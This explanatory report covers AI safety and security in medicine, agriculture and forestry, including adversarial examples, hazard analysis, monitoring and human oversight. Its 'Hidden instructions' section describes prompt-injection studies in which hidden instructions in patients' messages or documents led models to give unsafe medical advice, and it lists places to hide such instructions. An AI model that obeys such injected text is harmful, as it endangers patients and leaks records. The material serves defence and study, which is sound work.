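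Holzinger compares the disturbance to salt-and-pepper noise, which misrepresents the cause. If the same 10,000 pixels changed by 0.01 in random directions, the effects would mostly cancel out, and the probability would typically stay between 4.8% and 5.2%. A test with noisy photographs therefore provides little evidence of resistance to an attacker. Neural networks are more complicated than this example, but they often respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

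### Who would alter a medical image

To use the formula, an attacker needs to compute gradients, which requires a copy of the model or of another model similar enough that the same changes fool both. The attacker also has to alter the image before the model receives it. Someone with that much access to a hospital's systems could do harm more easily, for instance by deleting the image or swapping two patients' results.

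Insurance fraud is a more plausible motive, because a clinic already controls the images it submits and would profit from a wrong answer. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when its software rated the photograph as probably malignant, a dishonest clinic could alter photographs of harmless moles, and patients would have unnecessary operations. A farmer could similarly alter photographs of hail damage submitted to a crop insurer.

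This argument is based on incentives rather than recorded cases. The clinic could also send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, which takes no mathematics, but an adversarial example still looks like the right patient's mole if a person checks it. Insurers could make both kinds of fraud harder by having an independent doctor examine some patients.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by including them in its training. Instead of the ordinary expected loss, the developer minimises

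E_(x,y)~D [max_(δ∈Δ) L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Δ is the set of changes the model should withstand, such as all changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. For each training image, the software searches Δ for the change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that altered image, and repeats both steps many times.

The search slows training. For a neural network, it also finds only an approximate worst case, so an attacker who searches harder may still succeed. The model has no particular protection against changes outside Δ. A network that withstands slight changes in brightness could still fail if someone rotates the photograph or puts a sticker beside the mole.

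Holzinger calls the choice of Δ a question for each field and suggests involving human experts. If Δ is too small, it gives no useful protection. The tree-stress model shows why the choice requires knowledge of the field, since a Δ that includes colour changes as large as those caused by drought would train the model to ignore the sign it is supposed to detect. Even with a sensible Δ, the model may have to stop using faint features that predict well but are easy to alter, which can make it less accurate on ordinary images.

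### Hidden instructions

Language models have an additional weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as text in the same input. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that material and the model follows them. The attacker can type the instructions directly or hide them in something the model will read later, such as a referral letter.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models on 12 medical problems, simulating 108 conversations with an attack and 108 without. In the attacked conversations, a program added instructions to the patient's request for treatment, sometimes backed by invented studies or guidelines. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of these conversations, compared with 4 of those without an attack.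 At the follow-up two turns later, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the attacked conversations.

The researchers also tested three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on one dangerous case. The models recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in 14 of 15 conversations with hidden instructions and in none without them. Newer models may respond differently.

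The second test simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that altered her messages. Someone who controlled her browser could also rewrite the chatbot's answers directly, without manipulating the model. The results are therefore better evidence of how vulnerable the models were than of how likely this attack is.

Hidden instructions in documents are a more realistic danger, since many outsiders can send a hospital a letter or an image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, which covers models that interpret both images and text, lists invisible characters, images and file metadata among the places to hide instructions. A doctor reading the letter would see nothing unusual. The harm can go beyond bad advice. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that if an assistant with access to patient records is poorly secured,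 an attacker could get it to reveal who has HIV.

Lee and colleagues argue for blocking the injection itself, because manipulated recommendations look much like normal ones and filtering them out afterwards is unreliable. A hospital can also limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do. If an assistant that summarises letters can't open other patients' records or change prescriptions, a hidden instruction can spoil the summary but do little else. The Finnish forestry assistant that searches only its association's articles is less exposed than one that searches the web, though someone could still tamper with the articles.

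### Intrusion into hospitals and food companies

Attackers can do great damage without fooling a model. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). In such an incident, a sepsis alert may stop working even if its model is accurate and robust. Nurses used to receiving alerts would need to know that it was down.

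Food companies have faced similar attacks. In 2021, the meat producer JBS paid criminals $11 million after they disrupted its slaughterhouses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In autumn 2026, hackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of European supermarkets, spoiling food and causing fires (GAO, *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern*). A farm's milk tank or barn ventilation could be similarly vulnerable if its controls are online.

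Farmers also depend on systems they do not run. ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) describes a November breach at the US Department of Agriculture that affected mapping, payments and contracting. The department shut the systems down, and on the fifth day of the disruption the Iowa Farmers Union asked when farmers could make and receive payments again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that the department and the Food and Drug Administration had not rehearsed since 2024 how they would respond to a cyberattack on the food sector.

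### Tractors and forest machines

Many modern tractors send data to their manufacturer and receive software updates over the internet. The same connection can allow someone to disable a machine remotely. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, the owners locked it remotely. That was a legitimate use, but an intruder with the same access could disable farmers' tractors.

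When many farms depend on one manufacturer's cloud, a single break-in could affect thousands of them during the same harvest week. The farmers might also have to bear the loss. Dara and colleagues cite an agreement in which John Deere disclaimed responsibility for damage to farmers' crops, land, machines or profits.

Self-steering machines also rely on satellite signals, which are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. This is called jamming, and a well-designed tractor responds by stopping or handing control to the driver. Spoofing, in which the transmitter imitates the satellites, is more dangerous because the machine may accept a false position and keep going. A harvester could then cross a property boundary and fell a neighbour's trees. Comparing the satellite position with data from wheel sensors and cameras helps detect spoofing, since a false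 position usually won't match.

Dara and colleagues say that farms relying on AI and automation are generally more vulnerable to hacking and sabotage, but they give no attack rates. Evidence on forest machines is even scarcer, so the harvester example shows only what could happen.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers now use AI to break into systems of every kind. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers combine cheap AI models with software designed to test an organisation's defences. AI agents then search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people can, and at low cost.

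The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The agents are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity, although future versions may be stealthier. The main change is that attackers can now find old mistakes within minutes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

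The FBI issued a warning on 5 December about AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that attackers have used one tool, ARTEX, against ten sectors, including health care, since at least August. Farming and forestry are not among the sectors named, possibly because attackers target them less or because victims there report less. The New Mexico and USDA incidents happened during the same months, but the timing alone does not show that the attackers used AI.

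In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the FBI recommends automatic containment because these attacks move quickly. This means that software disconnects a suspicious device without waiting for a person to decide. Since a patient may depend on a device, a hospital would have to choose in advance which ones it can safely disconnect.

### Why old equipment stays unrepaired

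On 1 December, after two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). Many hospitals and farms cannot update that fast. A scanner may stay in use long after its operating system has stopped receiving security updates. Even when an update exists, the manufacturer may have to confirm that the scanner still works safely with it, and the hospital has to take the scanner out of use while patients are waiting.

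A tractor can last for decades, and its owner is unlikely to risk a failed update during harvest. Small farms rarely employ anyone to look after their computers, rural internet connections can be slow, and some updates require a visit from the dealer. The number of updates is growing. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Each published fix can help attackers work out how to break into machines that haven't received it.

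Hospitals can protect a machine they cannot update by putting it on a separate network that has no direct internet connection and allows only the traffic the machine needs. A dairy farmer can do the same with a milking robot only if the robot works without its manufacturer's cloud service, so it is worth asking about this before buying one.

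## How errors become harm and how harm is prevented

A driverless tractor can injure a farm worker because a hacker has taken over its steering or because the worker was kneeling out of sight in a tall crop. Safety covers harm from any cause, so it depends on the model, the machine, the people nearby and the place where they work.

A machine can be unsafe even when its model is accurate. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024) gives the example of a sensor that classifies every object correctly but takes one second to do it. A machine moving at 25 km/h travels 6.94 metres in that second, before it begins to brake. A good guard can also keep people safe when the model is mediocre. A robot that often fails to detect people will hurt nobody in a fenced field if opening the gate cuts its power.

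### Hazard analysis

Engineers examine the whole system with a hazard analysis. They list what could hurt someone, rate how severe and how likely each injury would be, add controls, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they add more controls or give up the task.

The table shows part of an invented hazard analysis for a driverless tractor that mows a tall forage crop. Workers sometimes enter the field to mend water pipes. Every hazard listed could kill someone, so the hazards differ mainly in likelihood.

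| Hazard | Likelihood without controls | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A worker kneels in the tractor's path, hidden by the crop | Several times a year | Low speed in tall crops, a second kind of sensor, a rule against entering the field during mowing |
| Someone walks up from the side as the tractor turns | A few times a year | Side sensors, a pause and a warning sound before each turn |
| Dirt or rain blinds the camera | Most weeks | A separate check of image quality that stops the tractor |
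| The owner disconnects a sensor that keeps stopping the tractor for dust | Likely within a season | Fewer needless stops, a tractor that won't start without the sensor |

The last hazard is realistic. *Validation Scores* warns that owners may bypass a sensor that causes too much downtime, and AgUpdate reports that people already disconnect the switches that stop a mower's engine when the driver leaves the seat.

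Rough numbers help judge the remaining risk. Suppose a worker is in the tractor's path ten times a year and the camera misses a kneeling person one time in 20. The tractor would then hit someone about every two years. If the rule about entering the field cuts the ten occasions to one, and a second sensor cuts the misses to one in 200, the expected rate falls to one collision in 200 years. A farmer might accept that, but a manufacturer with 10,000 such tractors in use would expect 50 collisions a year.

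*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes an analysis of a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light strong enough to injure people. The riskiest case was a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moved between rows.

The same steps work for software that recommends a dose of a blood thinner. One hazard is entering the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, which could make the dose 2.2 times what it should be and cause fatal bleeding. A fixed maximum dose and a warning about unlikely weights would catch some of these errors, whatever the model calculates. But if a 50 kg patient's weight is entered as 110, the number still looks plausible, so the software might also compare it with the last recorded weight.

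### When to stop or hand over

A system should stop, or hand over to a person, when the probability p of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of stopping:

p × C_error > C_stop, which means p > C_stop / C_error.

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the tractor must stop whenever the probability of hitting someone is above 1 in 10,000.

Even that ratio is probably too low. If a needless stop costs €2 in lost time, the ratio implies a cost of €20,000 for hitting a person, whereas governments typically value a prevented road death in the millions. If hitting a person is assigned a cost of €2 million, the limit would be 1 in a million.

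The probability depends on the setting as well as the model. Suppose a tractor uses the same camera and software in two fields, and the camera misses one person in 20, reporting a clear path. In a field where someone is in the way on 1 in 1,000 stretches, the chance that a person is there despite a clear report is about 1 in 20,000, so the tractor may continue under the first limit. In a field full of pickers, where someone is in the way on 1 in 50 stretches, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, so the tractor must stop.

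The rule also covers only one decision at a time. If a tractor made one decision a second, each with a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 of hitting someone, it would hit about three people in eight hours. A manufacturer therefore needs a separate limit on the total risk.

Stopping can also cause delay or harm. Software that declines to recommend a dose leaves the patient untreated until a pharmacist or doctor steps in. Handing the decision to a person works here because there are usually minutes to spare, but a tractor seven metres from a worker has to brake by itself.

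### Why the model's own probability is not enough

Models rarely give reliable probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000. Many scores are poorly calibrated, and checking the small ones takes a very large test. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials, even if the detector makes no errors. Those trials would also have to include the unusual cases that cause accidents, such as a child asleep in the grass.

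*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small detectors on 4,306 photographs. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%, so their scores were not comparable. Sandireddy then used conformal prediction to set thresholds from images with known fires. Keeping misses to 5% produced false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images, and keeping them to 1% raised that to between 6.7% and 21.9%.

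At a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, this method would sound the alarm for every image, because it needs at least 9,999 known fire or smoke images to set a threshold for that target and each run had about 1,150. Some of the missed images had a score of zero, so no useful threshold would have caught them.

Engineers therefore add safeguards that do not rely on the model's estimate. If two sensors each miss one person in 100 and their errors are independent, they will both miss one person in 10,000. But if a tall crop hides one person in 1,000 from both sensors, they will both miss about 11 in 10,000. A camera and a radar are a stronger safeguard than two cameras side by side, because dust can obscure both cameras' view but affects radar less. Each extra sensor can also cause needless stops.

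Another safeguard checks whether a sensor is fit to use. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a program that detects dirt, raindrops or fog on a tractor's camera. TUM's *New Safety Model for Autonomous Tractors Presented* (2025) reports an accuracy of about 98% in predefined hazardous scenarios, but real fields will also produce scenarios that were not predefined.

Hard limits apply whatever the model predicts, and the simplest is a speed limit. A tractor that takes one second to start braking and then slows by 3 metres per second every second needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 km/h, but only about 3 metres from 8 km/h. If the crop hides people until they are 5 metres away, only the lower speed lets the tractor stop in time. KAN's *Highly automated agricultural vehicles* describes another limit, for machines working in a closed-off area. After someone has gone in to do maintenance,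 automatic work may resume only when everyone has left, the entrances are closed and a person outside has confirmed this by hand.

### Farm and forest machines

The evidence on person detection comes mostly from trials and technical tests, and figures on injuries per hour of driverless work are hard to find. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) reports one of the better results for hidden obstacles. Its camera system looks for objects beneath a rapeseed canopy as a field robot moves, and reached an AUC of 0.973. The lightest version needs 14 milliseconds per image, fast enough for the robot to stop in time. This AUC is good, but it falls far short of showing that the system misses only one obstacle in 10,000.

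People at work are also harder to recognise than pedestrians on a street. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) points out that orchard workers take up many poses and that plants often hide part of the body. The review *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a laser scanner that detected upright people, but it is unclear whether it would detect someone who had fallen or was tying a shoelace. The same review describes an autonomous tractor with blind spots at its sides and rear.

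Test procedures are beginning to cover such cases. The *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) from ARRNet, a British network on farm-robot regulation, repeats each trial at different distances and angles, in different light and with the person partly hidden. The robot stands still during this test and must pass it before attempting the network's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025).

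Animals are at risk too. The Danish Technological Institute's *SAVA* project is testing sensors to detect young animals hiding in grass. It cites a 2017 estimate that machinery hits up to 20,000 fawns a year in Danish fields. Most of those machines presumably had drivers, so a driverless mower with good sensors could hit fewer fawns than a human driver does.

Forest machines are further from autonomy. *From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0* (Holzinger, Schweier and colleagues, 2024) reports that remote control is commonly available but autonomous operation is still to come. Taking the operator out of the cab removes one person from danger, for instance while trees are being cleared after a storm. *DigiForest* (2026) reports field tests in which a harvester automatically cut chosen trees using a map made beforehand. Such a map cannot show a hiker who arrives later. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards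 CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) reports finding no relevant safety information on manufacturers' websites for the commercial forestry robots it examined.

### Wildfire cameras and false alarms

Wildfire cameras have been in daily use for longer. Software scans their images for smoke, and a person usually checks its alerts before they go to firefighters. In *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, Pineda and Peterson (2026) describe an Arizona fire in March that firefighters held to 7 acres after analysts confirmed an alert. The check is necessary because the software can raise false alarms. One company's software once mistook a snow blower for smoke (WHQR, 2026).

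In California, the cameras still miss many fires or detect them late. According to Government Technology, the state fire agency CAL FIRE counted 7,553 wildfires in its area in 2024. The cameras detected 1,668 of them (22%), including 636 (8%) before anyone called 911. For 2025, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* quotes CAL FIRE as saying the system sent alerts for 3,600 fires, more than half of them before a 911 report. That implies over 1,800 early detections, but Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) reports more than 900 for the Alert West platform. The two figures may cover different cameras or be counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

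Some fires are missed because they are too far from a camera, and better software cannot detect a fire that no camera can see. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) reports that only 49.8% of 817 Californian fires in 2024 were within 10 kilometres of a camera, though 92.8% were within 32 kilometres.

Correct alarms can also be a nuisance. Lawson (2024), in *AI Camera Technology for Bushfire Detection*, gives a forest manager's figures from the Green Triangle, a plantation region in southern Australia. From December 2023 to March 2024, the cameras produced 97 alerts, 54 of them for confirmed fires. Over the next six weeks they produced 1,608, nearly all for fires people had lit to clear vegetation. The software had identified the smoke correctly, but the managers grew tired of the messages and struggled to pick out the unplanned fires. A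 list of permitted burns would have helped them more than higher accuracy.

Waiting for confirmation reduces ordinary false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a detector raised false alarms on 52% of harmless video clips. Requiring detections to persist over time cut this to 4%, and the system still found 23 of 24 fires. The test had only 49 clips, but it is a good example of an effective safeguard compensating for a weak model.

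General-purpose AI models raise few false alarms on wildfire camera images but miss much of the smoke. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on single frames. The models found 51% to 64% of the smoke and raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of clear frames. When also given a reference image from the same camera, they found 55% to 74% of the smoke, but the false alarm rate of four models rose to between 2.4% and 6%.

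### Incident reports on medical devices

Medicine has a formal system for reporting harm. In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The makers of these devices may report more diligently than others, so the figures don't show that their devices are the most dangerous. Two reports recorded a death, and neither description identified the device as the cause.

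The reporting form suits broken hardware better than a model that slowly gets worse or works badly for one group of patients, because such failures do not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which could reveal that a model fails at particular hospitals.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) shows how little can be concluded from reports of device malfunctions and injuries. The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the years after. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Without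 the number of operations, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from wider use.

Recalls are a firmer measure because they show that someone acted on a fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices that took the same route to market. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, after a median of 458 days.

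*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that a similar share, 5.8%, had been recalled, and notes that this is lower than for devices without AI. So AI devices seem to be recalled less often, but earlier. The share may be low partly because their errors are hard to notice, since a scanner that overlooks a tumour still appears to be working.

### Monitoring after deployment

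To investigate an error, people need a log of the time, the input, the output, the model version, the alarm threshold, the sensors' condition, what the person or machine did next and, eventually, the true outcome. Forest machines can already record much of this. *FORWARD* (2025) contains time-stamped events, positions, movements and video from a machine that carries timber out of Swedish forests. If a machine hit someone, investigators could use such a log to tell whether the camera missed the person or the brakes responded too late.

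The log also helps developers detect drift, a gradual distribution shift after deployment. The surest sign is a rising error rate, but the true outcomes needed to calculate it may arrive months later. Until then, developers can monitor the inputs and outputs. If the average conductivity in the mastitis warning's data jumps overnight, a sensor has probably failed. If the number of alerts doubles, either the herd or the model has changed. These checks can miss a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

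A small random sample catches more. Suppose the tree-stress model was wrong about 10% of crowns when its developers validated it. Each summer, a forester visits 200 crowns chosen at random and expects about 20 errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, 30 or more errors would occur less than 2% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to investigate. The sample must include crowns the model classified as healthy, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses.

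Treatment can make it harder to measure the accuracy of hospital alerts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as false. A successful system can therefore seem to get worse, so reviewers need to read some of the records instead of relying on the final diagnosis.

In forestry, it may take decades to learn whether a prediction was right. If a model predicts which stands will survive future droughts, its developers cannot wait until 2060 to test it. They can run it on images from 2000 and compare the predictions with the trees that have died since, though past results are less reliable evidence of how it will perform in a warmer climate. They can also check for early signs of decline, such as slower growth or thinner crowns, on plots that foresters measure every few years.

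The limits for withdrawing a system should be set before anyone starts using it, because money already spent and habit will make it harder to withdraw later. If a tractor fails to detect a person in conditions its safety case covered, it should stop work at once, however good its average performance. If a system's performance declines slowly, it should be compared with the alternative, since a weaker sepsis alert may still be better than none. Sometimes it is enough to restrict how a system is used, such as by keeping the tractor out of tall crops until it has better sensors.

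Withdrawal can take a long time. At the end of the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A hospital or farm that depends on a system therefore needs another way to do the work in the meantime, and people who still know how to use it.

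## Supervision by doctors, farmers and foresters

Many safeguards rely on a person. An analyst confirms the smoke before firefighters set out, a farmer examines the cow, and a doctor decides whether an alert means sepsis. Human oversight means the arrangements that let someone understand, check, override or stop a system. It works only if people notice the system's errors. Researchers have often tested whether they do in medicine, but rarely on farms or in forests.

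### Holzinger's case for an expert in the loop

Holzinger and colleagues define "human in the loop" as a way for an algorithm to learn by interacting with people. Others use the phrase for a person who approves or rejects a system's outputs. An expert who is good at teaching a model may still be poor at spotting its mistakes, so evidence that experts are useful in one role doesn't show that they are useful in the other.

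Their main argument concerns prior knowledge, and they express it with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ is a possible explanation, D is the data, and p(θ) is the prior, or how likely the explanation seemed before anyone saw the data. Suppose the tree-stress model detects a yellow crown, and such yellowing is twice as likely under drought as under a fungal disease. If the model's prior is 50% for each cause, it gives drought a probability of 67%. A forester who knows that the stand is on a wet valley floor might give drought a prior of 10%, and the same photograph would raise her estimate only to 18%. Holzinger and colleagues say that an experienced person can supply such a prior in a fraction of a second. Her prior can also be wrong, for instance if she hasn't heard that a new well has lowered the water table.

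Holzinger and colleagues argue that experts understand concepts that today's algorithms lack. An expert can therefore recognise an absurd output, or see from an explanation that a robot is following an irrelevant cue. An expert can also answer for a decision, which software cannot. They claim only that a person helps "sometimes".

Holzinger, Stampfer and colleagues describe a farmer-in-the-loop who would put her knowledge into the software that manages her farm. She would help define what counts as normal, so that the software alerts her only to abnormal events. A robot could refer cases it cannot classify to her, or show her two ways of moving and learn from her choice. The forester-in-the-loop would also train machines through his work, repair them, and work alongside partly autonomous equipment on steep sites. The researchers want him to take part in decisions throughout, because ground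 and vegetation vary too much for designers to settle every choice beforehand.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Holzinger and colleagues sort AI systems into four classes by how much they do without a person.

| Degree | What the system does | Farm example | Forest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Decides without any human intervention | A robot that finds and destroys weeds | Self-driving machines, still in development |
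| Automated | Completes a defined task by itself | A harvester that steers along the crop edge while the driver watches other processes | A cable carriage that travels by itself while the operator cuts logs |
| Assisted | Helps a person do routine work faster or better | A sprayer that sets the dose but lets the driver override it | A crane whose operator steers the tip while software moves the joints |
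| Augmenting | Adds to what a person knows or sees | Glasses that point out diseased leaves | A display that shows cutting advice in the operator's field of view |

The classes overlap, as Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge for assisted and automated farm systems. The classes also indicate little about how good the supervision is. The sepsis alert only assists, because a nurse and a doctor make every decision, but if they follow every alert, the software is in effect deciding. An autonomous weeding robot may be under better control than this alert would be if a farmer inspects a sample of the robot's work each evening.

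### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information that does not come from the system. A farmer can get it by squeezing some milk from the udder and looking for clots. A forester gets more of it by walking to the tree than by looking at the same aerial photograph as the model.

Supervisors also need time. Tuttle and colleagues found so many false sepsis alerts that nurses who took five minutes to check each alert would spend about two hours checking for every correct one. The operator of a forest machine makes some 4,000 control inputs an hour, more than one a second, so nobody could approve an automated machine's movements one by one. A supervisor can only watch for signs of trouble and stop the machine.

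The supervisor needs skill because she has to be right when the system is wrong, which may be in the hardest cases. Finally, she needs the authority to act. A contractor's driver may be reluctant to stop a driverless harvester if he loses pay for every idle hour. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, but a hospital can name a supervisor without giving her any of these four things.

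### Why a team can do worse than either member

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person accepts its correct answers with probability *f*, and replaces its wrong answers with correct ones with probability *r*. The accuracy of the two together is

a × f + (1 − a) × r.

This exceeds the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × (1 − f), that is, if the person corrects more errors than she introduces. That gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors for her to correct and more right answers that she might change to wrong ones.

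For example, a model classifies 900 of 1,000 tree crowns correctly, and a forester working alone gets 880 right. When she sees the model's answers, she wrongly changes 63 of the 900 correct ones. She corrects only 20 of the 100 errors, because seeing the model's answer makes her look less carefully. Together they get 857 right, fewer than either gets alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

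Accuracy can also be the wrong measure when one kind of error is worse than another. In the chest X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the reported rates imply that seven of the 50 images showed lesions. The AI alone missed two of the seven and raised three false alarms. Radiologists who saw its score and a heat map missed fewer than one of the seven on average but raised about ten false alarms. They were right on about 79% of the images, compared with 90% for the AI alone. If missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologists did better. Every radiologist had the AI score, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without it.

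### Automation bias in mammogram reading

A clear demonstration of automation bias in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

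| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale even without a suggestion, so some of the errors may have had other causes. Radiologists may also be less careful in a test than when a real patient depends on them. Still, the pattern agrees with the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased models made clinicians less accurate. Neither result supports relying on doctors to catch a model's errors.

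### Loss of skill

Relying on AI may also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it.

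The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the software with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because the study was observational, something else may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Perhaps the doctors had only got used to waiting for a marker on the screen, a habit they might lose after some practice, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell.

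A 2023 meta-analysis by Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials of AI software for colonoscopy and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44% of colonoscopies with the software and 36% without it. A centre could therefore find more adenomas overall while becoming more vulnerable to a failure of the software, such as during a cyberattack, when a hospital may lose its AI for days.

### Doctors and patients who consult language models

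Giving doctors a capable language model does not necessarily improve their diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work through written cases with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. The model's good answers could help only if the doctors asked for them and believed them, and many of the doctors had little training in using such a model.

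A second trial by some of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), was more encouraging. In it, 92 doctors had to decide what to do next for a patient, for instance whether to start a drug. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as the model alone. They also spent longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain.

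People without medical training seem to benefit less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used any source they chose, such as a search engine.

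When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without chatbots. In their conversations, users left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Such users supervise a chatbot poorly because they cannot tell which of their symptoms matter or which suggestions are odd. All the models in these trials date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would help most where users do not know what to mention.

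### MAI-DxO and what simulated cases show

In October 2026, *Science* published the results of a much stronger system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with the physicians' 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases.

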